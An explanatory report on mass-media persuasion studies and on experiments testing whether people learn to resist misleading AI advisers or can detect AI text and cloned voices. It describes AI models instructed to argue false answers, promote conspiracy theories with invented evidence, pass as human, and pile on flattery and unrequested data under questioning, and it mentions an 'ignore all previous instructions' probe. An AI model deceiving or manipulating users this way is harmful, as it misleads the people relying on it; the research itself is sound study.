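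The persuasion rate depends heavily on who counts as a viewer. When towns are compared within the same congressional district, having Fox News on cable raised the share of people who recalled watching it in the past week by an estimated 12.7 points. This implies that it persuaded about 3% of the viewers who were not already voting Republican. If only people whose diaries show at least half an hour of continuous watching count as viewers, the increase is 3.7 points. The same estimated effect on votes then comes from a much smaller audience, so the rate rises to about 12%. Comparing towns within the same county instead gives rates of 8% and 28%.

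The main weakness is the record of which towns had Fox News. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, found that nearly 40% of the places in the comparison group, which were counted as not having the channel, had it in 2000. The result also depended on choices of method. DellaVigna and Kaplan found no effect in an earlier draft, which gave small towns as much weight as large ones and included more towns with unreliable data.

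By the mid-2000s, almost every cable system carried Fox News, so Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number as another source of chance variation. People flicking through channels are more likely to stop at number 25 than at number 65, and cable companies often gave new channels the next free number and then left it unchanged. Cable companies do not seem to have given Fox News lower numbers in places where people already liked it. Satellite companies used the same lineup everywhere, and their subscribers in places with low cable numbers for Fox News did not watch more of it.

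A typical difference in channel position (one standard deviation) led people to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week, which raised the Republican vote share among them by 0.3 points. Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how their views move towards those of the channels they watch. According to the model, having Fox News on cable added 0.46 points to the Republican vote share in 2000, 3.59 in 2004 and 6.34 in 2008.

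The last of these numbers is much less certain than the 0.3 points. Average viewing was around 60 minutes a week, 24 times the difference that the experiment measured. Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association in an interview that the large effects come from scaling up small changes in viewing. Brookings' *Gauging the role of Fox News in our electoral divide* adds that the calculation assumes no similar network would have replaced Fox News, an assumption that may be unlikely.

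### Television in Russia and radio propaganda

The effects can be much larger where people have few other sources. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) studied the Russian parliamentary election of 1999, when NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. NTV reached about three quarters of the population. Which areas received it depended on the transmitters they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Where people could receive NTV, the government party's vote was 8.9 percentage points lower, the main opposition parties' combined vote was 6.3 points higher and turnout was 3.8 points lower. The transmitters were not spread at random, so these figures depend on statistical controls for other differences between places.

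The Russian case also shows that a persuasion rate can include people who were not misled. NTV broadcast criticism of the government that state channels left out. If Russians had learned to resist that criticism, they would have been worse informed.

In 1929, the Weimar government, which controlled German radio, introduced political news favourable to itself. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares districts by radio signal strength and finds that support for the Nazis grew more slowly where people could receive the broadcasts. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and took over the radio, and the effect reversed in the election five weeks later. Nazi radio later increased denunciations of Jews in places with a long history of antisemitism, but reduced them where antisemitism had historically been weak. Researchers normally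 assume there is no such backlash when they calculate a persuasion rate. The main difficulty for the study was separating the influence of radio from that of city life, because transmitters stood in or near large cities.

German listeners had heard political news on the radio for about four years when the Nazis took it over, but that experience did not protect them enough to prevent the reversal. It may even have made them more vulnerable, since people who already relied on the radio for news had some reason to keep believing it. A user who trusts an AI adviser could be in the same position if the developer changes the model.

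Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had about 30 million weekly radio listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 election and then turned against him. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Tianyi Wang (2021) uses differences in signal strength to estimate that a one standard deviation increase in exposure to Coughlin's programme lowered Roosevelt's 1936 vote share by roughly two percentage points. The effect was larger in Catholic counties and persisted after Coughlin left the air. County totals cannot show whether listeners changed their own votes or influenced their neighbours.

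The most disputed case is the radio station RTLM, which encouraged the killing of Tutsi during the Rwandan genocide of 1994. Rwanda is hilly, so some villages could receive the station while others nearby could not. In *Propaganda and Conflict*, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared how many people were prosecuted for violence in each. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, around 10% of the total, to the broadcasts. Most of the effect on militia violence came through neighbouring villages rather than direct reception. If so, people passed on the station's message through the same social process that could have spread resistance to it.

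Gordon Danning (2018) objected that living within range of a signal is a poor measure of listening to it. Scott Straus (2007), who had interviewed around 200 convicted perpetrators, had already concluded that radio set off only some of the violence and mainly reinforced face-to-face recruitment. His conclusion is partly compatible with the 10% figure, because recruiters may have been listeners. But that figure depends on a chain of assumptions linking terrain to reception, listening and prosecution, so it deserves less confidence than the finding that the radio had some effect.

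### Did the effects fade with experience?

Most of these studies measure an effect only once. The main exception is the research on Fox News, because the channel has been on the air for decades and several groups of researchers have returned to it.

DellaVigna and Kaplan explain why its effect might have faded. When a new channel praises a candidate, viewers who know little about the channel can't tell how much of the praise reflects the candidate's quality and how much reflects bias, so they think somewhat better of the candidate. Once they understand the channel's slant, they should discount its praise, and the effect should disappear. This resembles the change-of-meaning principle from the first section, applied to a source rather than a tactic.

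The Republican gain in towns that already had Fox News in 2000 showed no sign of fading by 2004. The Republican vote share in those towns rose by another 0.2 points relative to other towns, which is too little to distinguish from no change. Many of the other towns got Fox News in the same period, which should have narrowed the gap even if nobody learned to resist the channel. DellaVigna and Kaplan caution that Fox News may have gained more viewers in the towns that had it early, and a growing audience could have hidden some learning.

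Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2021) studied a much longer period in *The Effect of Fox News Channel on U.S. Elections*. For every presidential election from 2000 to 2020, they estimated how much the Republican candidate gained from Fox News having a cable channel number one standard deviation lower.

| Election | Republican gain from a lower channel number (points) |
|---|---|
| 2000 and 2004 | Close to 0 |
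| 2008 | 0.37 (not statistically significant) |
| 2012 | About 0.5 |
| 2016 | About 0.6 |
| 2020 | About 0.6 |

The effect also spread to other offices. It became statistically significant in Senate elections from the mid-2010s. Although Fox News mostly covers national politics, the effect eventually appeared in elections for governor too, in the second half of that decade. In surveys of about 661,000 Americans, people were also more likely to call themselves Republicans where Fox News had a lower channel number. In the published version, *From viewers to voters* (2024), Ash and colleagues again conclude that the channel moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right.

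Each number in the table is the difference between places after all the years of viewing up to that election, so it can grow even while each new year adds less. The effect did not shrink over twenty years, but its growth slowed. It rose by about 0.4 points between 2004 and 2008, by about 0.1 points in each of the next two intervals, and then not at all. Viewers who were slowly learning to resist would produce this pattern.

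Several other things would produce the same pattern. Fox News may have run out of people it could persuade, which would fit DellaVigna and Kaplan's finding of a smaller effect in Republican districts. Its audience may have stopped growing, or old effects may have worn off as quickly as new ones arrived. Ash and colleagues had audience ratings for only four years (2005, 2006, 2008 and 2020), so they could not calculate for every election how much each hour of viewing changed votes. Differences of a tenth of a point are also too small to interpret with confidence.

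The change in party identity also complicates the matter, because someone whom Fox News turned into a Republican in 2006 may still vote Republican in 2020 without having watched for years. The effect on their vote would have lasted, even though they may no longer be easy to persuade.

### What else could change the effect

Martin and Yurukoglu attribute the growth of the effect between 2000 and 2008 to people watching more Fox News and to its coverage becoming more conservative. Neither is a change in how easily a given broadcast persuades a viewer. Their model can't show whether that changed too, because it treats all viewers as equally easy to influence. A viewer who had become somewhat harder to persuade by 2008, but who watched twice as much of a more slanted channel, would still have been influenced more than in 2000.

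A shrinking effect would be just as hard to interpret, partly because of competition. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that ten additional cable channels reduced the effect of Fox News by 0.13 to 0.19 points. This gives some support to the claim that rival persuaders protect people, but the extra channels may simply have drawn viewers away, since people in every town could already get other political coverage from CNN and the main networks. Either way, American television added channels for decades, so the influence of any one channel could have fallen without its audience learning to resist it.

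An effect can also shrink because people who disagree with a station stop listening. Suppose 500 of a station's listeners oppose its party, and it wins over 10% of them, or 50 people. Ten years later, 400 of those 500 have stopped listening. If the station wins over 10% of the remaining 100, it gains only 10 people. Its effect has fallen by four fifths, even though each opponent who still listens is as easy to persuade as before. A persuasion rate would correct for this if researchers knew how many opponents were still listening, but they usually have to estimate y_0 from the whole population. Martin and Yurukoglu's model suggests that this kind of sorting is realistic. They estimate that by 2008 Fox News was further to the right than the position that would have won the most Republican votes, because its slant was driving away liberals it might have persuaded.

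People who stop listening to a misleading station protect themselves, but only from that station. If they have not learned what was wrong with its arguments, a new source can persuade them with the same ones.

A convincing test would show the same broadcast to long-standing viewers and to newcomers with similar politics, and check whether it persuaded the long-standing viewers less. It would also need to include honest broadcasts, to separate discernment from general suspicion. The work on Fox News falls far short of such a test. According to PsyPost's *Fox News exposure linked to Republican gains in elections over two decades*, Ash and colleagues still list as open questions whether the channel mainly influences older voters or people who already lean Republican.

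### The boycott of The Sun

People in Liverpool did turn against a newspaper, and researchers could observe what happened to opinion afterwards. In April 1989, a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium in Sheffield killed 97 supporters of Liverpool Football Club. The Sun, Britain's best-selling tabloid, falsely reported that the supporters had caused the disaster and stolen from the dead. People across Merseyside, the region around Liverpool, stopped buying it. Sales there are estimated to have fallen from 55,000 copies to about 12,000.

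The Sun was also the country's most widely read Eurosceptic newspaper, campaigning against European integration. The boycott therefore removed a long political campaign from Merseyside for a reason unrelated to Europe. Foos and Bischof (2022), in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion*, used surveys from 1983 to 2004 to compare attitudes there with those in the rest of northern England. After the boycott began, people in Merseyside became more favourable to the European Union than people elsewhere. An early version of the study found that Euroscepticism fell by 8 to 15 percentage points, according to a sceptical article in UnHerd (2019). Foos and Bischof also found that the boycott lowered Merseyside's vote to leave the EU in the 2016 referendum.

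The main weakness is that only one region had the boycott, so something else could have changed people's view of Europe in Merseyside, such as the large EU development grants the region received from the 1990s. Many readers also switched to The Mirror, a rival tabloid with different politics (Peat, 2019), so the comparison may partly reflect The Mirror's influence as well as the loss of The Sun. Foos and Bischof partly answer the first objection by showing that attitudes changed most among working-class voters, who had been the most likely to read The Sun, and among people who grew up during the boycott.

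This counts against the view that familiarity breeds resistance. Readers elsewhere in England went on seeing The Sun's coverage of Europe for decades, and everyone could know that the paper was partisan. If they had learned to ignore it, taking it away from Merseyside should have made little difference. Foos and Bischof point out that many people bought tabloids for sport and celebrities and came across the politics by accident, which may be one reason they did not learn to ignore it. Epistemic vigilance may be weak when people are not looking for arguments, and the same inattention could help a chatbot persuade people who open it for recipes or homework.

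The boycott is also a successful case of population adaptation, but through rejecting a source altogether rather than individuals learning to see through a tactic. People in Liverpool rejected The Sun over a lie that many of them could check, because they had been at the match or knew someone who had. They then enforced the boycott on one another. When Foos and Bischof had newsagents interviewed in 2021, more than thirty years later, 86% of those in the city of Liverpool did not sell the paper, while around 90% of those in the two neighbouring counties did. One newsagent said that customers had thrown things the last time the shop tried to stock it.

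A later study of the same boycott found that it also made people in Liverpool more left-wing. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Sun newspaper boycott made people in Liverpool more left wing, study shows*, this was partly because people changed their beliefs about the parties' positions. A reader who gets the basic facts about the parties from a slanted paper may reason carefully and still be misled. Knowing about persuasive tactics would not help such a reader much, because they need a second source for the facts.

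### From broadcasts to private conversations

Mass media are an imperfect guide to AI persuaders, and most of the differences suggest that AI would be harder to resist. Everyone who bought The Sun on a given day saw the same front page, so survivors, rival papers and eventually an official inquiry could contradict it in public. Outsiders can't contradict what a chatbot tells one person in private because they don't hear it.

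Chatbots can also change faster and less visibly than television channels. Fox News moved to the right over many years, while critics recorded its broadcasts. A developer can replace a chatbot's model overnight, and users may not notice. People took years to learn a television channel's slant, and similar knowledge about a chatbot could go out of date in a day.

Chatbot users have some advantages over radio and television audiences. They can ask for the other side of an argument and may get an honest answer, whereas Coughlin's listeners could not ask him for the best case for Roosevelt. Fox News viewers often share the channel's politics and enjoy hearing them confirmed, so they have little wish to resist. People may feel less loyal to software and drop it more readily after a bad mistake.

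Exposure also differs. Most of the effect of a single conversation with an AI fades within months, as the previous section described. Fox News and The Sun had small effects on any given day, but people were exposed to them for years. An AI adviser that people consult every day would combine the repetition of a newspaper with the back-and-forth of a conversation.

Researchers may also struggle to repeat this kind of study for AI. They could measure the effect of Fox News because neighbouring towns got it in different years. A new chatbot is available almost everywhere with an internet connection on the day it comes out, so there are few places without it to compare. Companies could create a comparison group by releasing a new model to randomly chosen users first and letting independent researchers survey both those users and the ones without access. Otherwise, a society's resistance to AI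 persuasion could rise or fall for years before anyone could measure the change.

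## What do people need in order to learn that an AI adviser is misleading them?

Years of exposure to a slanted channel or newspaper did not clearly make audiences harder to persuade, possibly because exposure is only the first step in learning. Suppose a man asks a chatbot which dishwasher to buy, and the chatbot recommends a bad one. Five things have to happen before this experience can make him harder to mislead.

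1. Exposure: he receives the advice and notices that it is advice.
2. Decision: he acts on it, so that something depends on whether it was right.
3. News of the outcome: he finds out that the dishwasher is bad.
4. Blame: he holds the chatbot responsible, rather than the manufacturer or bad luck.
5. Changed trust: he relies on the chatbot less the next time.

Any of these steps can fail. If the chatbot mentioned the brand while answering a question about plumbing, he may forget where he got the idea. If it changed his opinion about a war instead, he may never act on that opinion and see the result. If the dishwasher works, he may never learn that a cheaper one was better. If he does learn this, he may put the recommendation down to an honest mistake, even though the manufacturer paid for it. And even if he concludes that the chatbot is unreliable, he may still ask it next time because asking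 is easy.

### Advice with and without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the third step by telling only some participants the outcome. In each of four experiments, participants answered 30 questions with two possible answers, mostly about physics, probability and logic. For example, they had to say which would be smoother, a billiard ball or a model of the Earth shrunk to the same size. The questions were hard enough that students got only about half of them right.

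Each participant then spent up to five minutes discussing each of five questions with an adviser by text, and answered them again. The adviser was an AI model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half of the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched answers.

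In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the fifth conversation, the adviser persuaded 95% of participants if it had always been right, 80% if it had been right half of the time, and 61% if it had always been wrong. In the second experiment, 128 students had the same kind of conversations but never saw the correct answers. The adviser then persuaded 90%, 88% and 89% respectively, so after four wrong answers in a row it was about as persuasive as after four right ones.

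Persuasion was easy in these two experiments because the last question was one the participant had been unsure about. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. The third experiment, with 420 students, made persuasion much harder. Its last question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also assigned feedback at random and gave some participants a one-line hint that named an answer, in place of a conversation. The table gives the share of participants who abandoned their correct answer.

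| Adviser's record | Conversation, feedback | Conversation, no feedback | Hint, feedback | Hint, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% | 25% | 19% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% | 6% | 16% |

With feedback, participants relied far less on the adviser that had been wrong. Without it, they relied on the bad adviser slightly more than the good one, though that difference could be due to chance. The adviser's record also affected how much participants relied on one-line hints, which contain no tactics to recognise. Participants may have learned only whether following the adviser helped them, which is cruder than the persuasion knowledge described in the first section.

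The 67% in the table is less reassuring than it looks, because these people were almost certain of a correct answer and gave it up when an adviser with a perfect record told them to. Without feedback, the same adviser persuaded only 38%. Feedback had taught participants to trust the adviser, and that trust misled them when the adviser argued for a wrong answer. A politician whose AI adviser has been right for years is vulnerable in the same way.

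Even when participants saw the answers, they had trouble telling whether the adviser was deliberately misleading them or just making mistakes. In the first experiment, they rated the adviser that was always wrong at only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although most of them followed it on the last question. They thought it about equally likely that the adviser had made mistakes (5.7 out of 7) and that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). The difference matters outside a quiz because a chatbot that is merely bad at physics may still give good advice about recipes, while one instructed to mislead its user may be untrustworthy on any subject.

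### AI and human advisers

The fourth experiment compared advice from GPT-5 with advice from other participants. It included 386 Americans recruited online. Of these, 263 received advice, and all 263 saw the correct answers. Over all five conversations, including those in which the adviser agreed with them from the start, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and with a human adviser's answer 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, where 83% of people followed the AI when it disagreed with them and 50% followed a human who disagreed. Trust in the AI started high, and people mostly lost it through bad experiences rather than building it up through good ones.

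People also gave more weight to an AI adviser's record than to a human's. In the last conversation, 90% followed an AI that had always been right and 55% followed one that had been right half of the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This gives the adaptation argument some support, because people were less likely to follow an AI once they knew about its errors. But the human advisers were not experts. Even when they had the right answer to defend, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. A good record may not have persuaded people to follow advisers who explained their answers this poorly, and the result might be different for a doctor or an accountant.

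The first three experiments used students at a single American university, whose average age was about 21, and the fourth had no group without feedback. Participants earned no money for correct answers and had all five conversations in one sitting. Unlike most things people argue about, quiz questions have a correct answer, and few people are attached to a particular answer. On the other hand, the instructions warned participants that the adviser might be wrong, which many chatbot users don't keep in mind.

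### When people's own knowledge provides the feedback

A person who knows the subject can sometimes tell that advice is wrong without anyone confirming it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of this kind of learning. In the main study, 354 people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another 354 did so with a human partner. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human partners earned money for persuading them.

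When Claude argued for the wrong answer, quiz-takers chose it 46% of the time, compared with 35% when human partners did the same. Claude's overall success rate started about 13 percentage points above the human partners' but fell by about one point per question while theirs did not change, which would leave a lead of roughly 4 points by the tenth question. In a second study, DeepSeek v3 started about 7 points ahead of the same human partners and declined at a similar rate.

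Most of Claude's decline came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Its success on those fell by 1.6 points per question, while its success when arguing for right answers showed no significant fall. This looks more like people learning to tell good advice from bad than becoming suspicious of Claude in general. Liu and colleagues also found that quiz takers went along with Claude less often after they had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while it argued for a wrong one (60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise). This gap could arise because some people are harder to persuade than others, but it did not appear with human partners, so that is probably not the whole explanation.

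Another possible cause is style. The researchers had a newer AI model count repetitive phrasing and rhetorical habits, and it found about 5.3 per conversation for Claude and 3.1 for the human partners. Quiz takers may have begun to recognise these habits as signs of a sales pitch. If so, part of what they learned would be useless against a model that writes differently.

The quiz takers learned something even though they apparently did not see the correct answers between questions, whereas the students without feedback did not. This is probably because the quiz takers knew more about the questions. People who took the quiz alone got 70% right, so a false argument often contradicted something they knew. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People can't use such unreliable knowledge to judge an adviser.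 The quiz takers also had money at stake and twice as many conversations, which may also have helped.

A second obstacle was that students without feedback in the third experiment resisted many false claims in the early conversations, but did not trust the misleading adviser any less afterwards. When the adviser disagreed with them in those conversations, they accepted its answer 81% of the time if it was true and 48% of the time if it was false. They seem to have been sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

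### Do false claims give themselves away?

If true claims are more persuasive than false ones, people have some protection even without feedback. Jones and colleagues combined their experiments and found that this truth advantage depended on how confident people were beforehand. Among people who were 50% confident in their answer, the AI was only about 1 percentage point more successful when it argued for the truth. Among those 90% confident, the difference was about 17 points, mainly because people who were confidently right were hard to move. One-line hints showed no truth advantage, so discussion may help expose a false position. But people often consult an AI because they are unsure, which is when the truth had almost no advantage.

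Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, looked for a truth advantage on more emotional subjects. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it. In three of the studies, the AI was allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

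In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it promoted the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it. In the second study, the standard version produced changes of 11.9 and 12.9 points. Neither study found a significant difference between the two directions. Participants rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger and did not find it more biased. In a pooled analysis of all four studies, however, ratings slightly favoured the AI that argued against the theories, so the ratings don't reliably show that people can tell which AI is misleading them.

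Two results did favour the truth. In the first study, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with only 7% when it promoted the theory. In the fourth, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Arguing against a theory reduced the share who would post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while promoting it raised that share by less than 9 points, whichever model was used. People seem to be more careful about what they repeat than about what they believe, which may slow the spread of a falsehood but doesn't help people who already believe it.

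Corrections worked very well. After the conversations that promoted a theory, participants read that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted the first AI's false claims one by one. In the first study, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its starting level. The conditions were nearly ideal, since the correction came at once and the second AI had the whole transcript, which outsiders normally lack. Costello and colleagues did not test whether the corrected participants would resist the next misleading conversation, as people would need to do for a population to adapt.

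A user who carefully checks each fact can still be misled. In the third study, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. When asked to promote a theory, it then raised belief by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than the standard version did, partly because it sometimes refused to argue for the theory. When it did argue for the theory, it still persuaded people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context. Its effect when arguing against a theory hardly changed. In the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory still raised belief by about 11 points.

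The developer's choices made a large difference in the fourth study, which used newer models with their normal safeguards. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, and lowered belief by 14 points, so its users were safer without having learned anything. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points and Gemini 3 Pro by 16, although 41% of Claude's supporting claims and 89% of Gemini's were false.

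### Asking the adviser to justify itself

People who doubt an answer but have no other source often question the adviser. In a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, questioning GPT-4 tended to produce more persuasion. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* reports that the consultants used the model to decide which of a fictional company's clothing brands deserved investment, while the researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model sent more supporting statistics. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered and promised greater effort, but did not change its conclusion. Under further questioning, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to its partnership with the consultant. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that it gave users large amounts of data and analysis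 they had not asked for.

Walsh does not report how many consultants gave in, so the study shows how the model reacted but not how well the reaction worked. GPT-4 is also an old model. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI conceded in 11% of the conversations where it was defending a false answer and the participant disagreed at the start. All of these concessions came from GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations. This may partly be because the researchers had by then dropped some of the questions on which the false answer was hardest to defend, but they think the newer model may also be better at following instructions. If so, questioning an adviser will become less likely to reveal that it is misleading, and users will have to check its answers elsewhere.

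### Four weeks with the same chatbot

All of these experiments ended within a single session. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations with an AI in spring 2025. Each participant kept the same topic (climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics) and the same model (from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek or Mistral). After each conversation, participants rated how strong they still found their original arguments and how far the AI had changed their views.

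Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, found that people who began with strong convictions mostly kept them for all four weeks. Ratings typically moved by about 10 points out of 100 from one week to the next. Participants were more willing to say that the AI had changed their views than to change them, so some may have been impressed by its arguments without giving up their own position. People who trusted AI more, or were more agreeable or extraverted, reported more change. The word "only" in the title goes too far, because these are differences in degree and do not show that everyone else was immune.

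People who enjoy effortful thinking also reported more change in Talk2AI, but they were harder to persuade in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. The two studies measured different things, and a thoughtful person may readily admit that a discussion affected her yet still refuse to accept a wrong answer to a physics question. In the conspiracy studies by Costello and colleagues, people who trusted AI changed their beliefs more, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Experience may have made the frequent users more resistant, but they may also have differed from other people before they ever used AI. The measure combined movement towards and away from the theories, so we can't tell whether frequent users were better at recognising falsehoods or just less responsive to any argument.

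Talk2AI provides little evidence on whether people learn to resist AI persuasion. The models had a hidden instruction to point out fallacies in the participant's opening argument, but none to mislead anyone, and the website suggested ways for participants to challenge the AI. Participants did not find out afterwards whether the AI had been right. The study had no comparison group without an AI, and the final data included fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered. The participants' stable convictions may just mean that people rarely change their minds about climate change within a month.

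### Where feedback is quick, slow or missing

How well people learn about an AI adviser is therefore likely to depend on the subject.

| Subject of the advice | When people learn the outcome | What makes blame difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases, directions, simple repairs | Minutes to weeks | Little, if the failure is obvious |
| Health, diet, investment, careers | Months to decades | Luck, other habits, other people's decisions |
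| Politics, history, values | Rarely or never | No agreed test of what was right |

Purchases are the closest match to the experiments with feedback, although people learn more easily that a product is bad than that its price was too high. Buyers can't tell from using a working printer that they paid too much for it.

The main difficulty in spotting a misleading investment adviser is that results are noisy. Suppose tips from an honest adviser beat the market 55% of the time, and tips from one who takes secret commissions beat it 45% of the time. An investor who judges an adviser by whether more than half the tips succeed needs about 270 tips to be right 95% of the time. At one tip a week, that takes about five years, and the company could replace the AI model several times before then. Health advice is also hard to judge because many illnesses go away by themselves. Someone who takes a useless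 supplement for a cold will recover, and may trust the adviser more as a result.

In politics, even a voter who pays close attention gets almost no useful feedback. If her candidate wins and the economy declines, she can't see what would have happened under the other candidate. She can check a claim about last year's unemployment rate, but a persuader can mislead her with accurate figures, as the conspiracy studies showed. Changes in values are even harder to check. If a year of conversations makes someone care more about national security and less about privacy, no later event will show that the change was a mistake, and by then they may approve of it.

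Many people use the same chatbot for all of these subjects. They may come to trust it after seeing that its recipes and repair advice work, and then rely on it in politics, where they would not find out if it was wrong. None of these experiments tested whether trust carries over in this way. But some of the students gave up correct answers on the word of a previously reliable adviser, which suggests that a chatbot that is honest about nearly everything would be well placed to mislead people about the rest.

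## Can people still recognise AI-written text and cloned voices?

Many defences against persuasion begin with recognising who is speaking. A shopper who knows that software wrote a review can discount it, and a grandmother who realises that a caller is not her grandson can hang up. In January 2024, a robocall in President Biden's voice told an estimated tens of thousands of Democrats not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) report in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that a magician was paid $150 to make the fake audio.

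Recognising AI is often not enough to protect people from being misled. People who open a chatbot know that a machine is answering, yet in the experiments in the previous section they often still followed it to a wrong answer. People who know that a machine produced a message also still know little about whether it is honest. AI writes accurate summaries as well as fake reviews, and a patient who has lost her voice may speak through a clone of it. Recognition helps most when the deception is about identity, as when a stranger poses as a relative.

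Measuring recognition takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of AI items that people identify as AI, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human items that they wrongly call AI. If the two rates are equal, people can't tell the difference, however many AI items they identify.

### Ordinary readers

In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues published six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written a self-description. Their accuracy was 50–52%, about the same as guessing, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Readers relied on misleading cues. For example, they took personal pronouns as a sign of a human author (*LLM or Human?*, 2026), although AI models can use them too.

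Later tests with ordinary readers have had similar results. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news articles from 1,054 people, who could not reliably tell human articles from those of six AI models. Even articles from models small enough to run on a laptop fooled them. People who rated their own expertise higher judged more accurately. The paper also reports that accuracy fell after about 30 articles, but the average participant judged only about two, so few people can have contributed to that result.

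Teachers have more practice at spotting AI-written text and more reason to care, but they still often get it wrong. A systematic review, *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), includes a test of 63 university lecturers on passages resembling German academic theses. The lecturers correctly flagged 57% of the AI-written passages but also flagged 36% of the human-written ones. That is better than guessing, but a lecturer who acted on these judgements would wrongly accuse more than a third of honest students.

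People might have a better chance of recognising AI in a conversation, because they can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged text messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. Across 1,023 of these games, their choices depended heavily on the instructions given to the AI.

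| AI system | How often people chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a specific character | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, told to play the same character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

The character was an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Playing it doubled GPT-4.5's success without any new training, so a paragraph of instructions can remove many of the features that make an AI persuader recognisable. When GPT-4.5 played this character, people correctly identified the AI in only 27% of games and mistook the real person for a machine in the rest.

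Most participants made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. The most accurate ones said something bizarre to see how the other side reacted, or typed a command, such as to ignore all previous instructions. Few people would do either to a stranger who seemed friendly. Frequent chatbot users were not consistently better at the game.

### Readers who write with chatbots every day

Experience with AI writing tools made a large difference in another experiment. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to read non-fiction articles of up to about 1,000 words, judge whether AI had written each one, and explain why. Half the articles were by AI. Four readers who rarely or never used AI for writing correctly identified 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI. Five who often used it for writing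 or editing identified 93% of the same AI articles and mistook only 3% of the human ones.

The researchers then made the task harder by switching to other models, having GPT-4o paraphrase its articles, and finally giving o1-pro instructions meant to make its writing seem human. The table gives the five experienced readers' average rates, and the hit rate when at least three of them had to agree.

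| Source of the AI articles | Average hit rate | Average false-alarm rate | Hit rate of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 10% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 4% | 100% |
| o1-pro | 79% | 3% | 97% |
| o1-pro, told to seem human | 74% | 7% | 100% |

Paraphrasing made no difference, and the readers' majority vote misjudged only one of the 300 articles. The lower averages for o1-pro come almost entirely from one reader, who relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author. This reader had caught 87–100% of the earlier AI articles, but caught only 17% of o1-pro's, and none once its articles were written to seem human. The other four readers still caught about 93% of those. Expert readers can therefore still recognise text from a new model, but a reader who depends on one or two signs may suddenly lose that ability.

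The experienced readers noticed overused words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic conclusions. They also knew that people will repeat "says" where a model uses variations such as "notes" and "explains". The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI and thought that people write more grammatically than machines, when the opposite is true.

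Nobody trained these readers or told them which articles they had got wrong. They probably learned from their own work, since people who regularly ask chatbots for drafts see hundreds of examples that they know are AI-written. Most people lack such clear feedback. They see as much AI text on social media but rarely find out which posts it was. This may also be why frequent chatbot use did not help in the Turing test, where participants saw only a few short messages and the best models were imitating a person.

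Five people are too few to show how common this skill is, especially since Russell and colleagues chose four of them for their similarity to a daily AI user who had already scored almost perfectly. The test used models from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated it with those of 2026.

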